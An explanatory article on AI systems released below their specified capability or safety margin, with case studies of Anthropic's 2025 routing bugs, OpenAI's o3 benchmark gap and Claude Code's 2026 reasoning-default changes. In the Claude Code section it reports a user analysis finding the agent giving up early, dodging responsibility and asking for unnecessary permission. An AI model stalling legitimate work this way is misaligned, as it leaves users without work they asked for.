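# Releasing AI Systems Below Their Specified Capability or Safety Margin

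## What it means to release an AI system below specification

During the worst hour of 31 August 2025, Anthropic sent 16% of requests for its Claude Sonnet 4 language model to the wrong servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this to a routing error that a routine load-balancing change had made far more common.

An AI system is below specification when it gives its users less capability, or less protection against harm, than a stated standard (the *specification*) requires. What people actually use is the *shipped configuration*, which includes the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the precision at which the operator stores them, the reasoning settings, the operator's standing instructions, the filters around the model and the hardware it runs on. Changing any of these makes the product slightly different,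 even if the model name stays the same. *A Conceptual Framework for Requirements Engineering of Pretrained-Model-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that updates to models and prompts can silently change a system's behaviour, which makes the system hard to audit afterwards.

The *capability gap* is specified performance minus shipped performance, on the same task and measured the same way. The measurements must match because the same model can score differently under different test conditions. If a developer reports 80% on a test that allowed ten attempts per problem, and users who get one attempt see 70%, the extra attempts may explain the difference, and the developer may have shipped exactly the model it tested.

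The *safety margin* is the distance between how a developer expects a system to behave and the point at which it does unacceptable harm. Suppose the developer would not accept five dangerous answers per 10,000 hostile requests, and its tests find one. The measured margin is four per 10,000. If the testers missed some kinds of hostile request, or a filter sometimes fails, the real margin is smaller. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to quantify the margin and allow for gaps in earlier evaluations and for mitigations that might fail. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, included "appropriate safety margins" in the framework text it based on that code.

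Overselling or an operational constraint can put a product below specification. An *operational constraint* is a limit on computing power, response time, cost, hardware or staff that applies once the system is in use. For example, a model can pass every laboratory test but be too slow or too expensive to run in the same configuration for a hundred million people.

### What counts as the specification

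The specification for a bridge or a brake pad is a document. *Specifications* (2024), a paper on turning work with language models into an engineering discipline, divides such a document into a statement specification, which describes what a task should accomplish, and a solution specification, which gives whatever is needed to check the result. "Sort these numbers" comes with both, while "Write this customer a helpful reply" comes with neither in usable form. The paper argues that most tasks people give language models are ambiguous in this way, partly because people state them in ordinary language. *CAPE* (2025), which proposes requirements that a computer can check, is blunter: "Language models have benchmarks, preferences, and hope." Cars and robots with learned components do have safety requirements, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026)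 finds them scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and unwritten expectations.

So anyone who wants to know whether an AI system fell short has to take the standard from somewhere else. Often it is an announced score. In July 2026, in OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), the company said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model beats Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an index of coding ability "with max reasoning". Those three words belong to the specification, because a customer who runs Sol at a lower setting does not have the configuration that earned the score. (OpenAI's earlier o3 model is the best-known case of a score that came from more computing power than the released product used.)

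A written safety policy can also serve as the specification. Companies that sign the EU code commit to creating, implementing and updating a Safety and Security Framework, according to the text reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A company that releases a model without the protections in its own framework has missed its specification, even if the model's benchmark scores have not dropped. Promises to buyers can also set a specification, as when a carmaker says that the computer already in the car will be enough for self-driving, or Anthropic says that it aims for equal quality regardless of which hardware processes a request. The remaining source is law, such as the rules on how US federal agencies may use AI.

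These standards differ in how precise and how binding they are. Anyone with access to a model can measure its score again to a decimal place, but the score alone doesn't oblige anyone to keep serving that model. A legal requirement is binding, but its meaning can be disputed when it uses words like "appropriate".

### Where an operator can save

When someone sends a question to a language model, the operator's system adds its standing instructions and the earlier conversation, and the model reads all of this in one pass. It then writes the answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. The writing is slow because, as Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, explains, the chip has to stream the model's entire weight matrix through its arithmetic units for each new token. Time and energy therefore grow with the number of bytes the chip reads. Very roughly, the cost of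 one answer is

$C \approx R + T \times N \times b \times k + S$

where *R* is the cost of reading the input, *T* the number of tokens the model writes, *N* the number of weights it uses per token, *b* the bits per weight, *k* the cost of moving and processing one bit, and *S* the cost of the safety checks.

When the work goes well, engineers can lower *k* without giving anything up, which is harder to do with the other terms. OpenAI reports that rewriting its low-level GPU code cut serving costs by 20%, and that a better draft model raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. A draft model is a small model that predicts several tokens ahead for the main model to check in parallel. Since the main model accepts or rejects each prediction, a correct implementation should not lower the quality of the answer.

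The *reasoning effort* setting acts on *T* by controlling how much working a reasoning model writes out before its answer. This working accounts for much of the model's *test-time compute*, the computing power used to answer questions rather than to train the model. Halving the tokens roughly halves the cost of writing them and the wait. Answers to easy questions get little or no worse, but long proofs and complicated debugging may suffer a lot, so average quality over everyday traffic can look fine while users with the hardest tasks get much worse results.

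*Quantization* changes *b* by storing each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding error. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 35 at 4 bits, which can determine whether it fits on one machine.

*Distillation* reduces *N*. The developer runs a large model, the teacher, on a big collection of prompts and trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate its outputs. The student may copy the teacher's finished answers, or it may learn to match the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, which carry more information because they also show which other tokens were nearly as likely. The student takes less compute per token, but it can be weak on kinds of prompts that were rare in the collection. This can affect safety too, since a student that saw few examples of refusals may not learn to refuse when the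 teacher would. Distillation doesn't create a gap if the developer sells the smaller model as what it is. OpenAI sells its small GPT-5.6 Luna under a separate name at 80% less than Sol, so customers can decide whether it is good enough for them.

An operator can use routing to send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. This loses little if the requests are sorted well, but sorting errors leave some hard requests with the weaker model. In a dishonest version, which *API-TAIL* (2026) calls partial substitution, the provider answers a fraction ρ of requests with a cheaper substitute and bills for the advertised model. If the substitute costs 80% less to run, using it for a tenth of requests cuts the provider's running costs by 8%. If it also solves 20 percentage points fewer tasks, the customer's overall success rate drops by only 2 points, which is easy to miss.

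Retaining less context mostly lowers *R*, along with the memory the operator needs for each conversation. The operator drops or summarizes old messages, or limits how much of a file or search result reaches the model. OpenAI's agent software, for example, caps the output of each tool at 10,000 tokens unless the model specifies a different limit. The model may then lose an instruction from an hour ago, or the one relevant line in a long log. OpenAI argues that bloated context distracts a model, so trimming can also improve answers, depending on what is removed.

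A system's safety margin depends on its *safeguards*, which are measures added to the model to prevent harm, such as trained refusals, a filter or a human supervisor. Many filters are models that read the traffic, which takes computing power and time. An operator can cut back by using a smaller filter, checking only a sample of conversations or employing fewer reviewers. These changes reduce the safety margin, but a capability benchmark will not show the loss. Some users may even experience looser filtering as an improvement, because it blocks fewer innocent people.

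### Permission to fall short

Factories face the same problem when a part does not meet its specification, and quality managers have separate terms for permission given before and after the part is made. Both terms come from ISO 9000, the quality management vocabulary standard published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A *deviation permit* is permission to depart from the original requirements before making the product, according to the definition reproduced in *Deviation permit* by ERA, the EU's railway agency. A *concession*, given afterward, is permission "to use or release" a product or service that does not conform, according to ERA's *Concession*. Either one generally covers a limited quantity or period, and a specific use. Both definitions date from the 2015 edition, which ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced in May 2026 with some definitions modified.

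A developer that decides before training to support fewer languages than it had promised would need a deviation permit. A developer that finishes a model, finds that it misses a refusal target and ships it anyway would need a concession. This distinction is harder to apply to a model on a server, because the operator can change the product every day after release. Lowering a default setting in the third month after release is probably best treated as a concession on a service already running.

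American agencies more often use the term *waiver*, which broadly means a recorded decision, by someone with authority, that people may use a system even though it misses a stated requirement. Usage varies; NASA's *Deviation and Waiver (D/W) Process* (2023), the rulebook of its Ames Research Center, distinguishes a waiver, which simply authorizes noncompliance, from a deviation, which replaces the requirement with an alternative.

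The paperwork is much the same whatever the name. ISO 9001, the companion standard that sets requirements for organizations, requires a record of the nonconformity, the actions taken, any concession and the authority that decided, according to the compliance company ISMS.online. NASA asks for the exact requirement and its source document, the system affected, the period, the condition that will end the waiver, the justification and the remaining risk. The form can also include cost and schedule as relevant information. An approver who refuses must give written reasons, and a manager periodically reviews the archive for patterns, since a requirement that everybody needs waived may be a bad one. The paperwork can be short. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *SWIM Governance Policies Waiver Request Form* (2025), used for its information-sharing network, fits on a page and still includes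 an expiry date or condition and a signature.

A hypothetical concession for a chatbot could be just as short. It would record that the chatbot is required to run at the high reasoning effort used for its launch scores, but runs at medium effort, which scores four points lower on the coding test, because there are too few chips. The concession would apply only to free accounts and expire on 1 March or when the new data centre opens. It would identify the head of product, by name, as the person responsible.

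### A choice, a fault, or no change at all

A chatbot's user doesn't see this paperwork, if it exists. End users and outside auditors typically observe only a fixed interface and have no access to the operator's logs (*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, 2026). They can report only that the model seems worse than it did last week.

Sometimes the operator has deliberately lowered the reasoning effort, precision or context length, knowing roughly how much quality would drop and judging the added speed or the money saved worth it. Some of these choices can be detected. For example, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) notes that a change in reasoning effort is visible in the token counts that a provider returns.

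A system can also fall below specification because a supposedly harmless optimization has a fault. This happened in one of the two other bugs Anthropic had in August 2025, besides the misrouting. To pick the next token, Claude's software needs to find the most probable candidates, and on Google's TPU chips Anthropic used an approximate method because it was much faster. The approximation should have caused errors only among very unlikely tokens. Under certain batch sizes and model configurations, however, it returned completely wrong results, and the best token could be dropped. A workaround written in December 2024 for a related problem had hidden the fault, and the errors appeared when engineers removed it in late August, believing they had fixed the root cause. Anthropic then found that the exact method was no longer prohibitively slow, and switched to it.

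Users had suspected that the decline was deliberate, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded accusations that Anthropic was saving money on serving its models. Anthropic replied, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." Outsiders cannot verify that, and Anthropic has an interest in saying it, but the account of the compiler bug is detailed and awkward enough to be believable. The denial also does not rule out a permanently lower default set to shorten waiting times. Deliberate changes and faults can also coincide. The blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), in *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem*, describes a later month of complaints about Anthropic's coding tool in which a changed default and a caching bug overlapped.

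Sometimes a model seems worse even though nothing has changed. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so users can have bad days by chance. Someone who gives twenty tasks a day to a model that solves 70% of them will, if the failures are independent, see three failures in a row on about three days in ten. Users' expectations also change. Willison noted that Anthropic's troubles coincided with the release of GPT-5, the first rival he had found truly competitive for writing code in over a year. Anthropic said that the first reports in August were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback, and that its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

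Five questions help to establish what happened in a given case. For the misrouted Sonnet 4 requests, the answers are these:

1. What was the specification? Anthropic's aim of equal quality on every hardware platform, which is a promise to buyers.
2. What did users get? The error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% at the peak. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding tool, in that period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.
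3. Which constraint caused the difference? Capacity, indirectly. Anthropic has to spread a heavy load over many servers, and an adjustment to that spreading turned a small fault into a large one. Nobody decided to serve worse answers.
4. Whom did the company tell, and when? It had publicly acknowledged quality bugs by 9 September and published the full account on 17 September, six weeks after the first misrouted request.
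5. How did the gap close? Engineers deployed corrected routing on 4 September. It reached all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September and Amazon's cloud service two days later.

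## OpenAI's o3: announced with more computing power than it shipped with

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024. Willison noted at the time that access would begin with researchers willing to help with safety testing, so everyone else had to judge o3 by its scores. Two drew particular attention: 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, and just over 25% on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems. On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released a model under the same name, and independent testers measured 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 10% on FrontierMath.

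### What the two tests ask

The AI researcher François Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to test whether a system can pick up a new rule from a few examples. A typical task shows three pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and then a new grid to transform in the same way. The rule might be to delete the top and bottom shapes. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Each task follows a different rule, so solvers should not be able to prepare for it.

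People find the tasks fairly easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that crowd workers averaged 77% on the public evaluation tasks. Language models, which receive the grids as tables of digits, had done very badly, with OpenAI's GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024.

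FrontierMath comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a typical problem takes a specialist several hours and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works, and it submits a short program that returns the answer. A computer can check this answer, which is often a single number. When OpenAI announced o3, most rival models solved around 2% of the problems.

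OpenAI also paid for the test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that the public learned of the funding only on the day o3 was announced. This involvement is a good reason to be wary of the 25% score, but it doesn't explain the later drop very well, since OpenAI had the same access when it built the weaker o3.

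### What 172 times the compute bought

The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that runs ARC-AGI, tested the December model on 100 unpublished tasks, using two configurations at OpenAI's direction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that o3 scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per task and 87.5% with 1,024. Dividing the published token counts by the number of attempts gives roughly 55,000 tokens per attempt in both configurations, so the extra computing power went into more attempts rather than longer ones. With 1,024 attempts, o3 produced about 43 million words per task, nearly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, according to a calculation quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's smartest model could cost up to $30,000 per task*.

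ARC Prize did not explain how 1,024 attempts became one submission. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) argues that it was probably a majority vote, in which the most common answer wins. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts at a puzzle produce the right grid, 30% produce one particular wrong grid, and the rest are scattered among other wrong grids. Leaving aside the second submission that the rules allow, a vote among six attempts can easily select the wrong grid, while a vote among 1,024 almost never will. But when a wrong grid is more common than the right one, extra attempts make the error more likely. This would explain why a huge increase in compute helped, but not very much.

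Nobody outside OpenAI could say what the runs cost, because o3 had no price yet. ARC Prize has published three sets of estimates:

- In December 2024 it put the six-attempt run at $6,677 for 400 public tasks, or about $17 each, and gave no figure for the larger run, as Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted.
- In March 2025 it switched to the much higher prices of OpenAI's o1-pro. That made the smaller configuration about $200 a task, the figure in Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models*, and 172 times as much is $34,400.
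- In December 2025 it switched again, to the price of o3-pro, which gives $26 and $4,560.

Only the assumed price per token changed, not the amount of computation. ARC Prize had ranked the 75.7% result first on a leaderboard with a $10,000 spending limit, but at $200 a task, the 100 tasks would have cost $20,000, twice the limit.

The ratio between the two runs is more solid than any of the dollar figures. ARC Prize puts it at 172 times the compute, which is about 7.4 doublings, so

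$\frac{87.5 - 75.7}{\log_2 172} \approx \frac{11.8}{7.4} \approx 1.6$ points per doubling.

At the latest prices, the first 75.7 points cost about $35 each and the other 11.8 cost about $38,000 each. With the extra compute, o3 solved almost half of the tasks it had still been getting wrong. The estimate is rough because 100 tasks is a small sample. On the 400 public tasks, increasing the attempts from 6 to 1,024 added only 8.7 points.

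On the day of the announcement, Interconnects predicted that OpenAI would not give ordinary paying users this much computing power for a long time, and that most would get answers based on anything from a single attempt to a vote among ten attempts.

### The April release

When o3 went on sale, ARC Prize added a note to its December post saying OpenAI had confirmed that the released model was not the version ARC Prize had tested. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), which ARC Prize published on 22 April, reports that the released o3 scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium it returned only 93 of the 100 answers, and ARC Prize counted the missing ones as wrong. Neither setting reached 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test released in March.

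There is no official score for the high setting. Most requests timed out or failed, and o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the foundation, said the attempt used up a test budget of more than $50,000. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus quotes Knoop's post in *OpenAI's dirty December o3 demo doesn't readily replicate*.

Of the 37 answers, 82% were right, which looks close to the December result. ARC Prize refused to rank the score because the 37 were not a random sample. The earliest answers were right more often, and the unanswered tasks tended to be ones that models also failed at lower settings. With about 30 correct answers on 100 tasks, the true score could be anywhere from 30%, if o3 would have failed every unanswered task, to 93%, if it would have solved them all. Either way, a setting that leaves 63 of 100 hard puzzles unanswered is not much use to a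 customer who needs them solved.

On 18 April, Epoch AI published its own test, in which the released o3 solved about 10% of FrontierMath (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

OpenAI acknowledged that the model had changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of its technical staff, said that the production version was better optimized for speed and real-world use than the one in the December demonstration, and that results might differ. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI’s o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes Zhou as saying that the changes made the model "more cost efficient". But the itemized account came from ARC Prize, which published what OpenAI had told it. The account included an explicit warning that the test-time compute behind the preview was not available in the product.

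### Everything else that differed

Compute was only one of the differences between the December tests and the April ones:

1. **The model.** OpenAI told ARC Prize that the production o3 was a different model. It was also smaller, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*, and it could read images, which the preview could not.
2. **Tuning.** OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version for chat and other product uses, which can help with some tasks and hurt with others.
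3. **Training data.** OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks. It said that it had not directly trained the released model on them. The foundation publishes those tasks for training, so this broke no rule, but such practice can matter. When Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, replaced the digits in the grids with symbols such as "!" and "?", the accuracy of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, dropped substantially. They take this as a sign that it had become overfitted to the usual format.
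4. **Scaffolding.** This is the software around a model that runs its tools, manages its memory or combines its attempts. OpenAI produced its FrontierMath score with an internal setup, and Epoch AI used its own.
5. **The problems.** FrontierMath had grown. The version available at the time of OpenAI's announcement had 180 problems, and Epoch AI's retest used 290. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a major update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so neither 25% nor 10% is a very exact measure of mathematical ability.

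### How much of the gap was compute?

On ARC-AGI-1, the score fell 34.5 points, from 87.5% for the preview to 53% for the released model at medium effort. Compute certainly explains 11.8 of those points, about a third, because that part of the drop came from running the same model on the same tasks with fewer attempts.

The other 22.7 points separate the preview with six attempts from the released model at medium effort, which differ in compute and in everything else listed above. Less compute alone can't plausibly explain that gap. At 1.6 points per doubling, it would require a 20,000-fold cut, from the roughly 335,000 tokens per task that the preview used in its smaller configuration to about 17.

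But the first doublings of compute probably raise scores much more than the later ones. Moving the released o3 from low to medium effort added 12 points on ARC-AGI-1. Its cost per task roughly doubled on ARC-AGI-2, the only set for which ARC Prize's post gives costs. Vahdati and colleagues fit a line through many systems and find about 15 points for each tenfold increase in cost. At that rate, a 30-fold cut would account for the rest of the gap and leave around 10,000 tokens per task, which is plausible. Their line compares different systems, though, so some of the slope comes from better methods rather than more compute. Compute therefore explains at least a third of the ARC-AGI-1 gap and could explain nearly all of it. Narrowing that range would require running the released model with six attempts and a vote, or the preview with one attempt.

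The FrontierMath gap looks more like a result of test settings alone. OpenAI's December announcement gave o3 two scores on the benchmark, one no higher than 10% and the other above 25%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* summarizes a comment by Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, who explained that the higher results came from drastically longer reasoning than users could get. The lower score is about what Epoch AI later measured on the released model. If both December scores came from the same model and the same problems, then reasoning time and scaffolding, rather than the change of model, account for almost the entire drop.

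### Misleading, or an upper bound?

Marcus took the retests as proof that the December demonstration could not be trusted. OpenAI had sold several models with "o3" in the name, and none could reliably do what the livestream had shown. Marcus compared the affair to Theranos, the blood-testing company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Even if that comparison goes too far, OpenAI chose which configurations to show, kept the name, and gained four months of publicity from a level of performance it never offered for sale.

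In OpenAI's defence, the December figures were real measurements, and the most important ones came from an outside tester. ARC Prize published the scores together with the number of attempts, the 172-fold ratio and the warning about OpenAI's training on ARC tasks. o3 was not yet available to order when it was announced. Reporting what a model can do with almost unlimited compute also helps people anticipate what cheaper models may soon be able to do.

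This defence works better for FrontierMath than for ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI had published a lower FrontierMath score next to the high one, and the released model matched the lower score. Interconnects noted that in OpenAI's earlier o1 charts the solid bars showed results from one attempt and the shaded part showed results from a vote among 64, a detail many readers missed. On ARC-AGI-1, both published scores turned out too high. Even the "high-efficiency" configuration, which a reader could reasonably have taken for something like the future product, beat the released model at medium effort by more than 20 points, so a buyer who had discounted the 87.5% and relied on the lower score would still have been disappointed. OpenAI may well have expected to ship something closer to that configuration, and nothing public shows an intent to deceive.

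ARC Prize now lists the December model as "o3-preview". It had added the word "preview" before the release because the price was uncertain, as Knoop explained in Dataconomy's *OpenAI’s o3 costs way way more than you think* (2025). The notes to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* define preview results as unofficial and possibly based on incomplete testing. Relabelling helps prevent people from attributing an old score to a new product with the same name, but only if they consult the leaderboard. The December headlines still call the model o3.

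### Catching up with the preview

OpenAI never raised the released o3 to the announced level. In December 2025, a year after the announcement, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro became the first model on sale to pass the announced score of 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, scoring 90.5% at $11.65 a task. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think Preview had already matched the announced score at an estimated $44.26 a task, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*.

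OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 Pro's result as roughly 390 times cheaper than the o3 preview's, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* repeated the figure. Vahdati and colleagues object that most of the saving probably comes from running fewer attempts in parallel. The preview's six-attempt configuration supports their objection. It cost $26 a task, only about twice as much as GPT-5.2 Pro, though GPT-5.2 Pro also scored 15 points higher. Their survey has better evidence of real progress in Google's small Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which scored 84.7% at 17 cents a task, beating the six-attempt o3 preview at less than a hundredth of the cost.

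FrontierMath scores followed a similar pattern. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that as of September 2025 no model had averaged 25% in Epoch AI's tests, although GPT-5 came within a fraction of a point. A year later, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected version of the benchmark's hardest tier.

By late 2026, AI systems had come close to the maximum score on the first two ARC-AGI tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. On 4 December the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks with open-source systems that run offline. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best team scored 91.25%, compared with 24% for the previous year's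 winner.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% for $26,000 with the standard test software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it saves (ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). It had also scored 99.9% for $18,817 with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

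So scaffolding caused the difference this time, and the better result also cost less. Chollet had already said that similar settings for GPT-5.6 Sol were fair if every API customer could use them and testers reported the settings and the cost (The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored with the standard software, and TNW admits that its own launch coverage did the same.

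OpenAI's launch post for Astra said that "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", a disclaimer that would have been useful to o3's buyers. The post also contained a closer repeat of the o3 problem. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) used archived copies to show that OpenAI raised Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5% within hours of publication. OpenAI then said that the higher score came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy, and that it was looking into changing the number back.

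## Claude Code: lower default reasoning to cut delays

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a better configuration for a few weeks in early 2026 before Anthropic changed it, whereas OpenAI never sold the configuration that earned o3 its best scores. Claude Code consists of a Claude model and scaffolding that lets the model read a project's files, edit them and run commands. Between 4 March and 16 April, Anthropic made three changes to the scaffolding, each of which made the agent's work worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) is Anthropic's account of what happened, published on 23 April. The changes also affected two related products, but not developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API (its interface for other software).

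### Less thinking, from 4 March

Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with high reasoning effort as its default. Anthropic said in the launch post that the model could overthink simple tasks, and advised users who noticed this to switch to medium. The problem turned out to be worse than the post described, because at high effort the model occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen, and the extra tokens counted against subscribers' usage limits.

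In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results on most tasks, but with much shorter delays and without the occasional very long wait. On 4 March the company chose to make medium the default, knowing roughly how much quality would fall.

Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. This may be partly because the effort level controls more than thinking time. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, it also affects how many files Claude reads, how much it checks its work, and how far it continues with a task before returning to the user.

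The most detailed complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, who analysed the logs of more than 6,800 coding sessions. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that Laurenzo found Claude shifting from researching the code first to editing it first. Laurenzo's team also counted the times Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. According to TechRadar, the count rose from zero in early March to about ten a day. Lower reasoning effort would be expected to produce all of these changes. But Laurenzo dated the start of the decline to February, before the default changed, and Anthropic's account does not explain this earlier start. One possible cause is a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model determine how much to reason instead of working to a fixed budget. Fortune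 (2026) reports that it arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February.

Anthropic dates the reversal to 7 April and calls the lower default "the wrong tradeoff". Some customers seem to have waited longer. jc-aiwiki, which summarizes the weekly release notes, lists that week's return to high effort only for "non-subscription tiers". A week later, Fortune reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, planned to test high effort for Team and Enterprise customers. By 23 April everyone had high effort by default, and the newly released Opus 4.7 defaulted to the next level up, "xhigh".

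### Lost reasoning, from 26 March

Anthropic caches the part of a conversation that the model has already processed, including its earlier reasoning, so the model doesn't have to process it again with every message and only the new part costs full price. After a period of inactivity, the cache drops the conversation to make room for others, and the whole conversation costs full price when the user sends the next message. InfoQ quotes Cherny's extreme example of a user who returns to a 900,000-token conversation after an hour's break and uses up a large part of a usage limit with the first message.

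Anthropic planned to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour, to shorten the expensive request. After that, the software was supposed to keep everything again. Because of a bug, it kept deleting old reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current job was lost. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had started, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and pick odd tools.

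The bug also undid the saving, because a cache of this kind can only reuse a conversation whose beginning hasn't changed. Each deletion therefore forced the system to reprocess more of the conversation. Anthropic believes this is why some users' limits were running out unusually fast.

So this was a fault, although a working version would also have discarded some old reasoning to save tokens. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and was using "latency" as an excuse. Anthropic gives shorter delays as the reason in its summary and lower costs for users in its detailed explanation. The two reasons are hard to separate because processing fewer tokens is both faster and cheaper, for users and for Anthropic.

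Engineers took more than a week to find the cause, and shipped a fix on 10 April. The bug had got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests, and Anthropic's own staff, who use the product every day. Two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to reproduce. The company later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

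### Shorter messages, from 16 April

Opus 4.7 writes a lot. Anthropic considers this part of why the model is good at hard problems, but longer output uses more tokens and takes more time. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it changed Claude Code's system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more.

Several weeks of internal testing had found nothing wrong. But while investigating the complaints about Claude Code, engineers removed the instructions line by line and tested each version on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on 20 April. The instruction had shortened messages as intended, but the company had misjudged its effect on performance.

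It is less clear why limiting the text between steps would make the code worse. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ argued that the model detects mismatches between its output and its source while writing these notes, so it stops checking when it stops writing them. The user also claimed that similar instructions were still in the prompt after 20 April. InfoQ treats this as confirmed, but the reported evidence is that the user's script for countering the instructions improved the output, and reminders to check its work might help the model even if the instructions were gone.

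### What announcing a default achieves

Anthropic announced the 4 March change. In the release note, reproduced in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.68*, it told Max and Team subscribers about the medium default and how to change it, and it explained the reasons in a dialog inside the product. As complaints came in, Anthropic added a startup notice and an on-screen effort selector and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword that requests deeper reasoning for a single turn, but most users stayed on medium.

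Many users may have been happy with the default, but the release note gave them little reason to doubt it. The note described medium effort as "the sweet spot between speed and thoroughness" and gave no figure for the loss. To measure the loss themselves, users would have had to run the same jobs hundreds of times at both levels. Fortune reports that people on the Pro plan couldn't change the default in the desktop version of Claude or in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

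If medium effort solves three fewer tasks in a hundred, and one user in ten switches back, the average loss is 2.7 tasks instead of 3. So the announcement did little for the average user, but it gave dissatisfied users a date and a setting to blame, which they didn't have for the caching bug or the length limits. Their feedback then led Anthropic to reverse the default. (Users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later had to discover a cut in reasoning for themselves.) The announcement also gave Anthropic a defence. When Axios asked about the complaints for *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company pointed to a post by Cherny from 6 March telling users they could change the level at any time.

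If most people keep the default setting, choosing it is a release decision, like choosing which model to ship, and deserves the same testing. One reason to set the default effort higher is that users notice a long wait at once and can turn the setting down, but may not discover subtly worse code for weeks. In April, users told Anthropic they would rather start with higher intelligence and lower the effort themselves for simple jobs. The argument is weaker for newcomers, who may think a frozen screen means the product is broken and leave before they find any settings.

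### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

Anthropic made this statement in the same April post in which it described lowering the default on purpose. It had made similar promises before. In *Model output quality* (2025), a status notice of 9 September, the company wrote that it never intentionally degrades model quality "as a result of demand or other factors". In the full postmortem eight days later, it ruled out only intentional degradation due to demand, time of day or server load.

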